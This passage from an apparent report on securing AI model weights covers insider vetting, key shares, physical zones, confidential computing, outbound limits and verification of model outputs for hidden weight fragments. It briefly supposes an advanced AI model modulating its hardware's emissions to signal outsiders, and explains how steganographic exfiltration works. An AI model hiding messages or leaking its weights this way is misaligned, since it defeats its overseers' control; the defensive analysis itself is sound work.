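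Cloud companies that host weights raise a similar problem. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which host its weights. The post argues that Anthropic probably can't do this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. Outsiders can't check which document is right. In the example case, the register would have to list the host's staff who can reach the machines, and the developer would need evidence about them as well as its own employees.

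### Dual authorisation

Anthropic described its version of dual authorisation in the same report. An employee who wants access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. These controls make it harder for an attacker who has taken over one account to reach the weights.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter about who approves, requiring at least one of the two people to be a weight custodian from the highest of its five staff levels. Under the draft, software or split keys should enforce the rule so that staff cannot skip it when they are in a hurry. Each organisation decides which actions need two people, with emphasis on operations involving the most sensitive models or their keys. The draft builds on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards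 and Technology (NIST), which also suggests rotating the duty to make it harder for two people to plan a theft together.

The rule fails if people approve requests out of habit. A developer can measure this by planting false requests. If approvers refuse 45 out of 50, the developer can cite a refusal rate of about 90 percent in the case for similarly convincing requests, although a clever insider would write a more convincing one.

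Two-person approval also fails if one administrator can switch it off or add a friend to the list of approvers, so changes to the approval software need two people as well. In 2025, Anthropic said it still needed to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It was also using its own model, Claude, to help review routine code changes, mostly to less sensitive files. For code in the key system, a developer should be able to show that both approvals came from people.

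### Keys in hardware

Approval rules do little good if an administrator can read the key from a file. A hardware security module is a device that creates and uses a key internally without releasing it. Developers usually encrypt the 2 TB file with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key held inside the module. When someone wants to load the model, the module checks the approvals, decrypts the data key and sends it to the machine over a protected connection.

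The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would also require every AI chip in a weight enclave to have its own protected key storage, which the computer around the chip cannot read. A thief who controlled that computer would still not have the data key.

However, a master key stored in only one device is easy to lose. If all three archive copies depend on it and the device burns, the developer loses access to all three at once, which is a common-cause failure. Keeping a spare key in a safe prevents this but gives the thief a new target.

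### Key shares

The developer can instead split the spare key into shares. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses school geometry. To require two shares, draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and give each holder one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. One point alone is consistent with every possible secret, so a single holder learns nothing. To require three shares, use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. (Real systems do the same with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.)

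Suppose five people hold shares and any three can rebuild the key. If each share has a 5 percent chance of being lost in a year, independently of the others, and nobody replaces lost shares, the chance of losing at least three is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

If only two shares are needed, the key survives unless at least four are lost, which is much less likely. But a theft then takes two dishonest holders instead of three. This table uses an illustrative assumption that each holder has an independent 2 percent chance per year of agreeing to help a thief.

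| | Any 3 of 5 | Any 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that the key becomes unrecoverable | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| Chance per year that enough holders collude to steal it | 0.008% | 0.38% |

Moving from three shares to two makes loss about 40 times less likely and theft about 50 times more likely. Since a leak is permanent and the developer has other ways to prevent loss, three is the better choice here.

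Even so, three of five does not meet the example claim, which allows a 0.1 percent chance of having no loadable archive copy after two years. If nobody replaces lost shares in that time and the spare is the only surviving key, the chance of losing that key rises to about 0.8 percent. If the holders instead prove every quarter that their shares still work, and the developer issues a new set whenever one is missing, the chance over two years falls to about 0.016 percent.

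These figures depend on the holders being independent. Five colleagues who keep their shares in the same office could lose them all in one fire, and a thief who threatens one could threaten the others. The holders should live in different places and report to different managers. They also need a safe way to combine their shares, because anyone who controls the machine that rebuilds the key can take it.

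### A witnessed key ceremony

The internet has a well-tested procedure for using a key that nobody should hold alone. The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures starts from one root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages the root, keeps this key in hardware modules at two guarded sites in California and Virginia. It normally uses the key four times a year, in a scripted ceremony.

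Each site has seven "crypto officers", who are volunteers from the internet community and not IANA staff. At least three must take part.

1. Staff open two safes. One contains the modules and the other contains the officers' smart cards, in separate locked boxes. No staff member can open both safes.
2. The participants compare the serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags with the record of the previous ceremony.
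3. The administrator starts a laptop that has no hard disk from a read-only disc, and the participants check the disc's hash.
4. Three officers use their cards to activate the module, which signs the keys for the next quarter.
5. Staff seal everything in new bags and read out the numbers, and a witness signs the annotated script.

IANA streams the ceremony and publishes the records. Seven other people hold shares of the key that unlocks the encrypted backup, and any five of them can restore it.

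An AI developer could adopt nearly all of this for its archive. The main exception is publicity. IANA publishes the officers' names, but if a developer did the same for model weights, a spy could use the list to choose whom to bribe. The developer could instead use an outside auditor bound to secrecy as the witness, and publish the script without the names. The risks also differ. Misuse of the root key would leave forged signatures that others could detect, and IANA could replace the key, but someone who decrypts stolen weights in private leaves no such trace, and replacing the key afterwards does not help.

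### Emergency access and revocation

Strict procedures can also block the people they are meant to serve. In February 2020, a faulty safe lock delayed an IANA ceremony by several days. Two months later, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, a few staff ran the next ceremony while officers who had sent in their box keys watched by video. The staff signed nine months of keys at once so that they could postpone the following ceremonies.

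NIST warns that dual authorisation can be dangerous when people need to act immediately. This is less of a problem for an archive, since hardly any emergency requires someone to read archived weights within minutes. The urgent need is usually to stop access, so the developer can let any one custodian freeze the archive but require two to unfreeze it. Freezing should not erase the keys, because a single custodian could then destroy all three copies.

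Restoring the model after a disaster may require an emergency procedure, such as letting deputies stand in for absent approvers. Each use should still require two people, alert the security team and be reviewed the next day.

Revocation means withdrawing access from someone who has left or whom the developer no longer trusts. Cancelling a key share takes more work than cancelling an account and a badge, which takes minutes. The developer can issue a new set of shares to the remaining holders, but any three of the old shares would still rebuild the old key, so it must also destroy the old shares or change the key. If the person may have seen the data key, staff have to re-encrypt the file, which takes about 33 minutes at 1 GB per second, and destroy every copy encrypted with the old data key.

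None of this affects a copy the person has already taken. Permissions that expire automatically, as Anthropic's do, are therefore more useful than fast cancellation, because they end access even when nobody has noticed a problem.

### The Linwei Ding case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, is the best-documented insider case in the AI industry. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). The judge later set aside the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government or intended them to, but he let the trade secret convictions stand (Business Today, 2026). On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him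 to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. Google found most of these uploads months after they ended, when it searched its network history. Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he appeared to be at work.

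Ding took documents, and his method would not work for a 2 TB file, but the case shows how two of the controls described above could fail. Google's logs of the uploads were of little use until someone looked at them. And colleagues who will scan a badge as a favour may also approve a request for weights as a favour, so the approver should come from a different team and have no reason to do the requester favours.

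Insiders also know how the defences work. Anthropic removes some details of its current protections from its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly to keep them from attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees. A case should assume that an insider helping an attacker has read any such document.

### Vetting the people with access

Anthropic's 2025 security standard did not cover the insiders who matter most. It called them "sophisticated insiders" and defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. Two-party control still makes theft harder for them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets a higher bar. Its 262 controls address insider threats, among other threats, and RAND expects developers to be able to introduce the controls within six to 12 months. The example claim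 assumes that every attacker has the help of one authorised employee, so it cannot exclude sophisticated insiders either.

The SL5 draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, with obligations that increase at each level from SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) to SenL-5 (weight custodians).

| Level | What staff agree to |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
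| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also dual authorisation and giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after they leave |

Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the US government's security clearance form. At the top two levels, the employer also interviews the candidate and the candidate's references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

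Two-person presence rules increase the number of people a spy might target. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, so it needs at least nine custodians on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Thiergart and colleagues call the five levels the closest a private company can come to government clearance. A company can use only records it can lawfully obtain, whereas a government can also use its own intelligence. The draft suggests that developers may need classified contracts, shared information or new laws to make up the difference.

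Even with better information, screening could still flag mostly innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, one of whom is working for a foreign state, and its screening catches 80 percent of spies but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 51 people, each with a less than 2 percent chance of being a spy. The developer can't dismiss 50 innocent people to catch one spy, so it has to treat the flags as reasons to look more closely. Vetting also can't detect someone whom a foreign service recruits after the check. NIST's guidance notes that some insider crimes follow visible warning signs, such as continuing conflict with colleagues, but using personnel records to look for these signs raises serious privacy concerns.

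For these reasons, the example case should use vetting only as supporting evidence, and its argument has to hold even if one custodian is a spy.

### The cost to research speed

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that US clearance procedures are too slow for the AI industry and that government-style compartmentalisation, in which people learn only what their own task requires, would reduce researchers' productivity too much to be practical. Nobody seems to have measured the loss. Volkov and colleagues ask whether working in secure rooms would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten, but do not answer the question.

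The time lost to dual authorisation is easier to estimate. In an invented example, 30 researchers who each need direct access to weights four times a week and wait 20 minutes for approval would lose 40 hours a week in total, or about one full-time job, not counting the approvers' time. This is modest for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Compartmentalisation probably hinders work far more, because it stops people from hearing about ideas they did not know they needed.

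The SL5 draft tries to limit how much its rules slow research by applying the strictest ones only to the weight enclaves. There, people may run only tested and signed code and may not program interactively. Elsewhere on the secure network, researchers can still try out new code quickly.

Access rules can be strictest for the archive, because staff might open it only a few times a year. Even requiring three key holders and an outside witness each time would hardly slow anyone's research.

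## Containing weights with buildings, hardware and outbound limits

Approval rules and key shares control people who request access. The case also needs claims about walls, chips and cables, because an attacker can bypass those controls by breaking into the building, taking over a server or listening in on its wiring. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) contains a detailed public design for all three. It concentrates on what a developer has to plan years ahead, and the task force expects to refine it considerably.

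### From the fence to the weight enclave

Someone walking in from the street would pass through the draft's layers in this order:

1. **Outer layers.** Fences, building entrances and controlled areas give guards an early chance to notice an intruder.
2. **The Red Zone.** This hardened area holds every computer with a network path to protected information. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, without windows unless a safety code demands them. Each entrance has two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person slipping in behind the first.
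3. **The SL5 network.** Researchers work on this network inside the Red Zone. It has no connection to any outside network.
4. **The weight enclave.** This isolated part of the network holds the weights and the machines that must read them, for example to train the model, run it or study its inner workings.

The rules for the Red Zone come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US standard for rooms for handling highly sensitive intelligence. Such a room typically holds people, papers and a modest number of computers. The example model's 50 serving groups, with ten chips each, would give off 500 kW of heat if each chip used 1 kW (an invented figure). The cables that carry power in and the pipes that carry heat out must pass through the shell without leaving gaps. Thiergart and colleagues accept that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centres. They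 have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether separate Red Zones can share power and cooling.

Red Zones can be in different cities. The links between them run through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Weight enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly, and anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open question.

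RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more specialized building to withstand the same class of attacker. It would run only finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed inside. RAND believes developers could build one now with proven technology, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Researchers who change their code every day could not work there, but the building could be well suited to an archive copy that someone needs to load and question.

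Standards for ordinary AI data centres are at an earlier stage. In July, NIST released *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), an initial public draft meant to identify gaps in these centres' security.

### Whether the guards arrive in time

Even strong walls only delay an intruder, and alarms help only if someone responds. Sandia National Laboratories, which does much of the US government's nuclear security research, developed a method for analysing barriers and alarms together. An analyst lists the barriers and sensors along one route to the target, then estimates each sensor's chance of detecting an intruder and how long the barriers beyond that sensor would delay the intruder. A detection counts only if that delay is longer than the guards' response time.

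Take an invented route to a server in the weight enclave:

| Sensor | Chance of detection | Delay still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 0.5 | 12 minutes |
| Red Zone door | 0.9 | 7 minutes |
| Server rack | 0.9 | 2 minutes |

If the guards need five minutes, an alarm at either the fence or the door gives them enough time. Assuming the sensors fail independently, the chance that both miss the intruder is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the guards have a 0.95 chance of interrupting the theft. If they need eight minutes, only the fence alarm is early enough, and their chance falls to 0.5. If they need 15 minutes, their chance is zero, even though the chance that at least one of the three alarms rings is 0.995.

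ICD 705 uses two of these response times. Guards must respond within five minutes where sensitive material is kept in the open, and within 15 minutes where staff lock it in an approved container whenever the room is empty. The 15-minute rule looks useless in the example because the route has no such container. If the target were an archive drive in a safe that took another 15 minutes to open, the remaining delays would grow to 27, 22 and 17 minutes. Guards who took 15 minutes could then arrive in time after an alarm from any of the three sensors, and would have a 0.995 chance of interrupting the thief.

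An archive drive can therefore fit the 15-minute rule, but running servers can't be locked in a safe, so they need the five-minute rule. A developer that meets the five-minute response time also has to show how long its doors and racks can withstand someone with good tools.

The analyst repeats the calculation for every route, because an attacker who has studied the building will take the weakest. Guards who interrupt a thief may still fail to stop them. If the guards would win 80 percent of confrontations (another invented figure), the 0.95 chance of interrupting the thief gives a 0.76 chance of stopping them.

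The method is weakest against insiders. If the employee in the example claim can open the Red Zone door without raising an alarm, the chance with a five-minute response drops from 0.95 to 0.5. If the thief is an employee authorised to be on the site, the fence alarm doesn't help either, and the chance is zero. Against that thief, the case has to rely on two-person presence and dual authorisation.

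### Signals that leave without a cable

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves and draws power in patterns that depend on what it is computing. A spy with a sensitive receiver can sometimes reconstruct the data from these signals. The US government calls protection against this TEMPEST. Under the SL5 draft, the Red Zone has radio shielding and its own power conditioning, and nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks that process protected models in the weight enclave have a second shield, which must weaken signals from 1 kHz to 10 GHz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

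Leaks of this kind are usually slow, so the weights are an unlikely target. At a hypothetical rate of 1,000 bits per second, 2 TB of weights would take about 500 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. A thief who already had one of the encrypted archive drives would need only the key to decrypt it, so the shielding matters mainly because it protects the keys.

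Thiergart and colleagues give a second reason for the rack shields, which is that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages to a receiver outside by varying its computer's emissions on purpose. This is speculative, but the shield works the same way whether a signal is accidental or deliberate.

Shielding also gives a case unusually direct evidence, because a technician can put a transmitter inside the rack and a receiver outside and measure how much of the signal gets through. How much reduction is enough is still an open question, and the task force is considering a figure lower than 100 decibels.

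### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing shields weights in use by keeping them in a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. Before the developer's key system sends a key there, it needs proof that the protected area is real and not a program that imitates one. Attestation provides this proof:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip.
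2. When the chip starts, it computes hashes of the firmware and other software that it loads.
3. It signs the hashes with its identity key.
4. The key system checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the key system sends the data key in a form that only this chip can decrypt.

NVIDIA says its confidential computing software follows the same order, withholding a model's decryption keys until the check succeeds. The European standards body ETSI now lists decryption tied to particular hardware among the services of a secure AI platform, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). Irregular, a security company that wrote a white paper on confidential computing with Anthropic, notes that RAND strongly recommends the technology for SL4 and SL5 wherever it is available.

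The protection slows the model down. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites added delays of about 10 to 20 percent and reports that most companies therefore run their models without the protection. If a 15 percent delay reduced capacity by the same share, the developer of the example model would need 59 serving groups to do the work of 50, and would have nine more copies to protect.

The white paper on Anthropic's website describes two ways to bring AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, into the protected area. The accelerator can have its own protection, or the computer's main processor can extend its protected area to cover the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to have their own protection, because an attacker who has defeated the main processor would still face the accelerator's defences. They point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend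 on the main processor to isolate memory and verify code.

Current chips also offer little protection against someone with physical access to them. Jain and colleagues explain that confidential computing controls who may read the accelerator's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would slow the chip too much. An attacker who attached probes to the memory could therefore read the weights. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

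An attacker could also leak data by combining permitted operations. One approved operation might copy part of a table into working memory, and another might send that memory's contents out as an answer. Each is harmless alone, so a check of individual operations would pass both. Thiergart and colleagues mention two possible remedies. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of those leaks data.

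Developers cannot add most of these features themselves. Chip designers have to include them before they finish the design, which takes years, and it is uncertain whether suitable chips will be ready by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and one practical use of that effort would be to coordinate demand for such chips. Meanwhile, the draft calls for buyers to test a sample of each delivery, such as by trying to load unsigned firmware or to read the accelerator's memory from the host computer.

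In the example case, confidential computing can therefore support a claim about attackers who have taken over a server's software, but a claim about those with physical access to the server needs other evidence.

### Tamper response and secure weight modules

Tamper response is one source of evidence for a safety case. Sensors in a device's casing detect drilling, opening or abnormal voltage, and the device then erases its encryption keys. It erases the keys rather than the weights because wiping a 256-bit key takes a fraction of a second, while overwriting a 2 TB weights file takes about half an hour, by which time the thief may have unplugged the drive.

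An automatic response also changes the path analysis. In the earlier example, the rack sensor was worthless because guards needed five minutes and the thief needed two. If the rack wipes its keys as soon as that sensor goes off, its detection counts as well, and the chance of stopping the theft rises from 0.95 to 0.995. The developer would not want the fence alarm to trigger a wipe, since a deer could set it off. Even at the rack, a false alarm could lock the developer out of its own model, so the developer has to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of loss in the safety case.

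Erasing the keys does not protect weights that a chip has already decrypted, so the device must also clear its working memory. Memory chips can hold their contents for seconds after losing power, and for longer if an attacker chills them, so cutting the power is not quite enough. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection wherever readable data exists, including the parts of the chip that do the computing. They leave the choice of sensors and responses to each developer.

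A more ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, tamper-resistant hardware built to protect model weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what would improve AI security most. The group ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. The rankings are opinions about what is worth developing, and a case written now cannot cite a module as protection.

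A hardware security module that could run the example model looks hard to build. A module for keys is a small computer in a sealed box. One that ran the model would have to seal in at least ten chips, remove at least 10 kW of heat (at the invented figure of 1 kW per chip), and still let technicians replace failed parts.

### Scrambling the layout of memory

CloakLM, Jain and colleagues' system, is a cheaper measure for companies that run models on rented machines. It deals with attackers who get raw data from the hardware without controlling the software that runs the model. Such an attacker might use another customer's machine on the same network, or clip a device onto the connection between the main processor and the accelerator. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network exactly from the traffic on that connection.

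These attacks work partly because the usual software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Someone with a raw copy of the memory can therefore work out where each layer begins and what shape its tables have. CloakLM makes this harder in three ways:

- It shapes the traffic between processor and accelerator, so that an eavesdropper captures less and captures it less cleanly.
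- It shuffles weights within and between layers.
- It scatters the pieces across the accelerator's physical memory.

The software that runs the model keeps a map of where the weights went, so it can read them as usual. Jain and colleagues report speeds close to normal on Llama and Qwen models, without hardware changes.

CloakLM does not stop an attacker who takes over the operating system or can read the scrambling map. Jain and colleagues aim to make attacks harder and do not claim to keep the weights secret. All the weights remain unencrypted in memory, and an OC4 team with a year to work might put the pieces back in order. In the example case, scrambling could count as an extra obstacle to attacks on a serving group that runs on a rented machine, but no claim should depend on it alone.

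### How long a copy takes to leave

The outbound limit works differently from the other measures, because it assumes that they have failed. Suppose an attacker controls every computer in the weight enclave. The time needed to send out a copy is:

time = file size in bits ÷ (rate × share of the link the attacker can use × compression factor)

The example model's weights take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. An attacker who can use all of a 1 Gbit/s link and does not compress the file needs 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, to send it out.

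| Outbound limit | No compression | Tenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 5.1 years | 185 days |

The compression factor is the least certain input because it depends on techniques the attacker has invented, whereas the rate depends on the developer's own equipment. Quantisation from 16 to 4 bits gives a factor of four. Research from 2026 suggests that thieves could compress weights much further, so tenfold compression is an example and should not be treated as the worst case.

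Compression also affects the 50 GB threshold in the top claim. If a thief can shrink the whole model to 200 GB, 50 GB is a quarter of it rather than a tenth, and the developer should lower the threshold.

At an outbound limit of 1 Mbit/s, an attacker would need 4.6 days to send out the threshold amount of 50 GB. Only time during which the archived weights are open inside an enclave counts towards those 4.6 days. If staff restore an archive copy twice a year for 12 hours each time, the weights are open for two days over the two years of the claim. An attacker who took over the whole enclave each time could send out at most about 22 GB.

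An enclave that runs the model around the clock has no such advantage. Its outbound limit would have to be about 6 kbit/s to keep an attacker from taking 50 GB in two years. Otherwise the developer has to detect the theft within days and cut the link.

The outbound limit must sit in hardware that computers inside the enclave cannot reconfigure, such as a link that physically cannot go faster. Inbound traffic can be much faster. A data diode, which RAND includes in its design, carries data in only one direction, for instance because one end has a light source and no light sensor. Code and training data could come in through a fast diode while answers go out over a slow link.

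To support the claim, the developer can flood the link from inside and measure how much data gets out. It also has to show that no other route exists by tracing cables, checking every drive that leaves the room and relying on the shielding described earlier. The limit protects only large files. A key or a description of a training method is small enough to pass through almost any link, which is another reason to keep master keys inside hardware modules.

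### What researchers and customers need to send out

Thiergart and colleagues do not say what the limit should be. The right limit depends on the size of the model, the attacker, and how much legitimate output has to leave.

At about 4 bytes per token, a limit of 1 Mbit/s allows about 31,000 tokens of text per second, far more than a team of researchers could read. Automated research needs more bandwidth. For example, if 1,000 AI agents each wrote 50 tokens per second to colleagues outside the enclave (invented figures), their combined 50,000 tokens per second would exceed the limit.

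Research into a model's inner workings is harder to fit within the outbound limit. If the example model has 100 layers and produces 16,384 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token, sending all of them out would require 3.3 MB per token, which would take 26 seconds at 1 Mbit/s. This research therefore has to happen inside the enclave, under its stricter rules for code.

The draft suggests several ways to save outbound capacity. Software in the enclave can combine results before sending them, or remove the "thinking" text that a model writes before its answer. The protected model can also send short plans for experiments to less capable models outside the enclave, which then carry them out.

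A popular public service needs to send far more than 1 Mbit/s. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes in one calculation that a provider sends out 1 TB of text a day, in messages averaging 2 KB. That is 500 million messages a day, or an average of 93 Mbit/s. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would send out the example model in two days, or in under five hours with tenfold compression.

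Limiting each server's output separately would not help much. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and has each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, so the limit has to apply to the servers' combined output. The SL5 draft says that an outbound limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a developer needs other controls if it isn't.

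### Checking answers for hidden weights

Rinberg and colleagues propose one such control, which reduces the share of traffic an attacker can use. They assume the attacker controls the server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. For example, the attacker might use "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer would collect the bits.

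The defence relies on how models choose words. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second run with the same prompt, model and seed should make nearly the same choices. A separate verification server repeats the calculation for a random sample of past answers and looks for tokens that an honest run would have been very unlikely to produce. It can check all the positions in an answer at once, which is several times faster than generating the answer.

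Honest runs differ slightly because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In the experiments, this left the verifier accepting more than one token at only about 2 percent of positions. The attacker can hide data only at those positions, and a choice between two acceptable tokens carries one bit. If a model chooses from 131,072 possible tokens, an unchecked answer of 500 tokens could carry up to 8,500 hidden bits, or 17 per token. If the verifier would accept two tokens at 2 percent of positions and only one everywhere else, the same answer can carry 10 bits.

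Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four public models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real user prompts. For the largest model, they calculate that an attacker who wants to stay undetected could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity. This slows a theft at least 200-fold, so stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

In the formula above, the attacker's share of the link becomes 0.005. With 1 TB of daily traffic, the attacker would need 400 days to exfiltrate the example model at full size, or 40 days with tenfold compression. The attacker would reach the 50 GB threshold after ten days. Rinberg and colleagues assume the weights cannot be compressed, so their figure of 200 days applies to a file that is already as small as possible.

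The sample can be small. If 1 percent of 500 million daily messages carried hidden data, a random sample of 110,000 would almost certainly include at least 1,000 of them. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but its introduction gives 0.01 percent. Those rates would produce 10,000 and 100 false alarms, respectively, for every million honest tokens checked. At either rate, a single suspicious token is weak evidence, so staff have to look for patterns across users or machines. Rinberg and colleagues do not recommend a particular way to do this because they can't know how an attacker would spread the data.

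The result also depends on several assumptions, each of which would need its own evidence in a case:

- The attacker has no other route out, such as the timing of messages or a stolen drive.
- The verification server is honest.
- A log that nobody can alter records every prompt, answer and seed.
- The attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check.
- Every outgoing message belongs to a real incoming request.

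The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, so the method adds an entry to the register and another machine to defend. It is also uncertain how well the numbers carry over to the example model, which is more than 30 times larger than any model tested by Rinberg and colleagues. An attacker could look for prompts that leave more choices open than ordinary ones, and Rinberg and colleagues say nobody has yet measured how much this would help.

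Verification limits only a thief who wants to stay unnoticed. A thief who doesn't mind setting off alarms can still use the link's full bandwidth and finish within hours, possibly before anyone has read the first alert. A developer that relies on verification therefore has to decide in advance how many failed checks will cut off its customers, and have the system cut them off automatically.

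## Moving weights between sites

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative and an armed escort brought the weights of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The weights were to be installed on Venado, a supercomputer with no internet connection. This account comes from *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote for Vox after visiting the laboratory in January 2026.

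Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The laboratory did not mention briefcases or guards, so it has confirmed the installation but not how the weights were transported. Even so, this is the best-documented physical transfer of a frontier model's weights.

The public accounts leave out most of what a security case would need, such as whether OpenAI encrypted the drives, who held the keys, and what happened to the drives afterwards. The guards mattered most if the drives were unencrypted, because anyone who stole a briefcase would then have had the model. If the drives were encrypted and the keys travelled separately, a thief could not have read the weights, and the guards would mainly have prevented tampering and delay.

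The delivery also gave another organisation a copy of the weights. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised a selective review of how the laboratories use its models, with safety advice from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. A developer in this position would also need a register entry naming a custodian at the laboratory.

### Encrypted links

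A developer can also send weights over a network. At 10 Gbit/s, the 2 TB example model takes 27 minutes to transfer, and no courier is needed. But an attacker who taps the cable can record the whole transfer without interrupting it and keep the recording in the hope of decrypting it years later.

The SL5 draft calls for two encryption devices from different manufacturers, each adding a layer of encryption with its own key. Matching devices at the other site remove the layers in reverse order. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this the "Rule of Two". Thiergart and colleagues also require each device to pass validation at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Government contractors can get devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard. The draft leaves open whether Level 3 is enough against the strongest states.

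Two layers protect best when they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each device has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 0.01 percent. If both devices use the same software library, and that library has a 0.5 percent chance of such a flaw, the chance that both fail is at least 0.5 percent, or 50 times higher. The case therefore needs evidence that the components inside the devices are independent, even if the devices come from different manufacturers.

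The draft also calls for protected cabling, meaning hardened conduit with alarms, wherever weight enclave traffic leaves the Red Zone. US rules for classified rooms require such cabling only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft extends the requirement to encrypted traffic between buildings. A developer can install it across a campus, but probably could not do so along a thousand kilometres of fibre owned by a telephone company.

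Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether long-distance links can be secured against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. They also haven't settled how to provide backups for devices that cut the link when they fail. If each site's pair of devices works 99.9 percent of the time, a link that needs both pairs will be down for about 17 hours a year.

### Encrypted drives

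For transfers above an enclave's outbound limit, the draft requires encrypted physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards", which it does not specify.

A thief has to be physically close to a drive to steal it, and someone will notice if it doesn't arrive. Shipping drives also lets the developer use a one-time pad, a form of encryption that no future computer can break. One-time pads are usually impractical because the key is as long as the message, but here the developer only has to buy a second drive for the key. The developer fills one drive with 2 TB of random bits and the other with the weights combined, bit by bit, with those random bits. The weights can't be recovered from either drive alone. If different couriers carry the drives on different days and nobody ever reuses the random bits, a thief has to steal both.

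The main disadvantage of moving weights on a drive is that the drive can carry an attack into the building. Nevo's proposal for a national SL5 effort lists the malicious placement of portable devices among its attack methods. A developer that has isolated an enclave from networks could undo that protection by plugging in a drive that someone altered in transit.

### What the rule would do to distributed training

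In a large training run, groups of chips process different text and then combine the changes to the weights that they compute, called gradients. For the example model, one full set of gradients takes up 2 TB at 16 bits, as much as the weights. If two sites exchanged gradients every ten seconds (an invented interval), the link would have to carry 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction, which is more than any outbound limit that protected the weights could allow.

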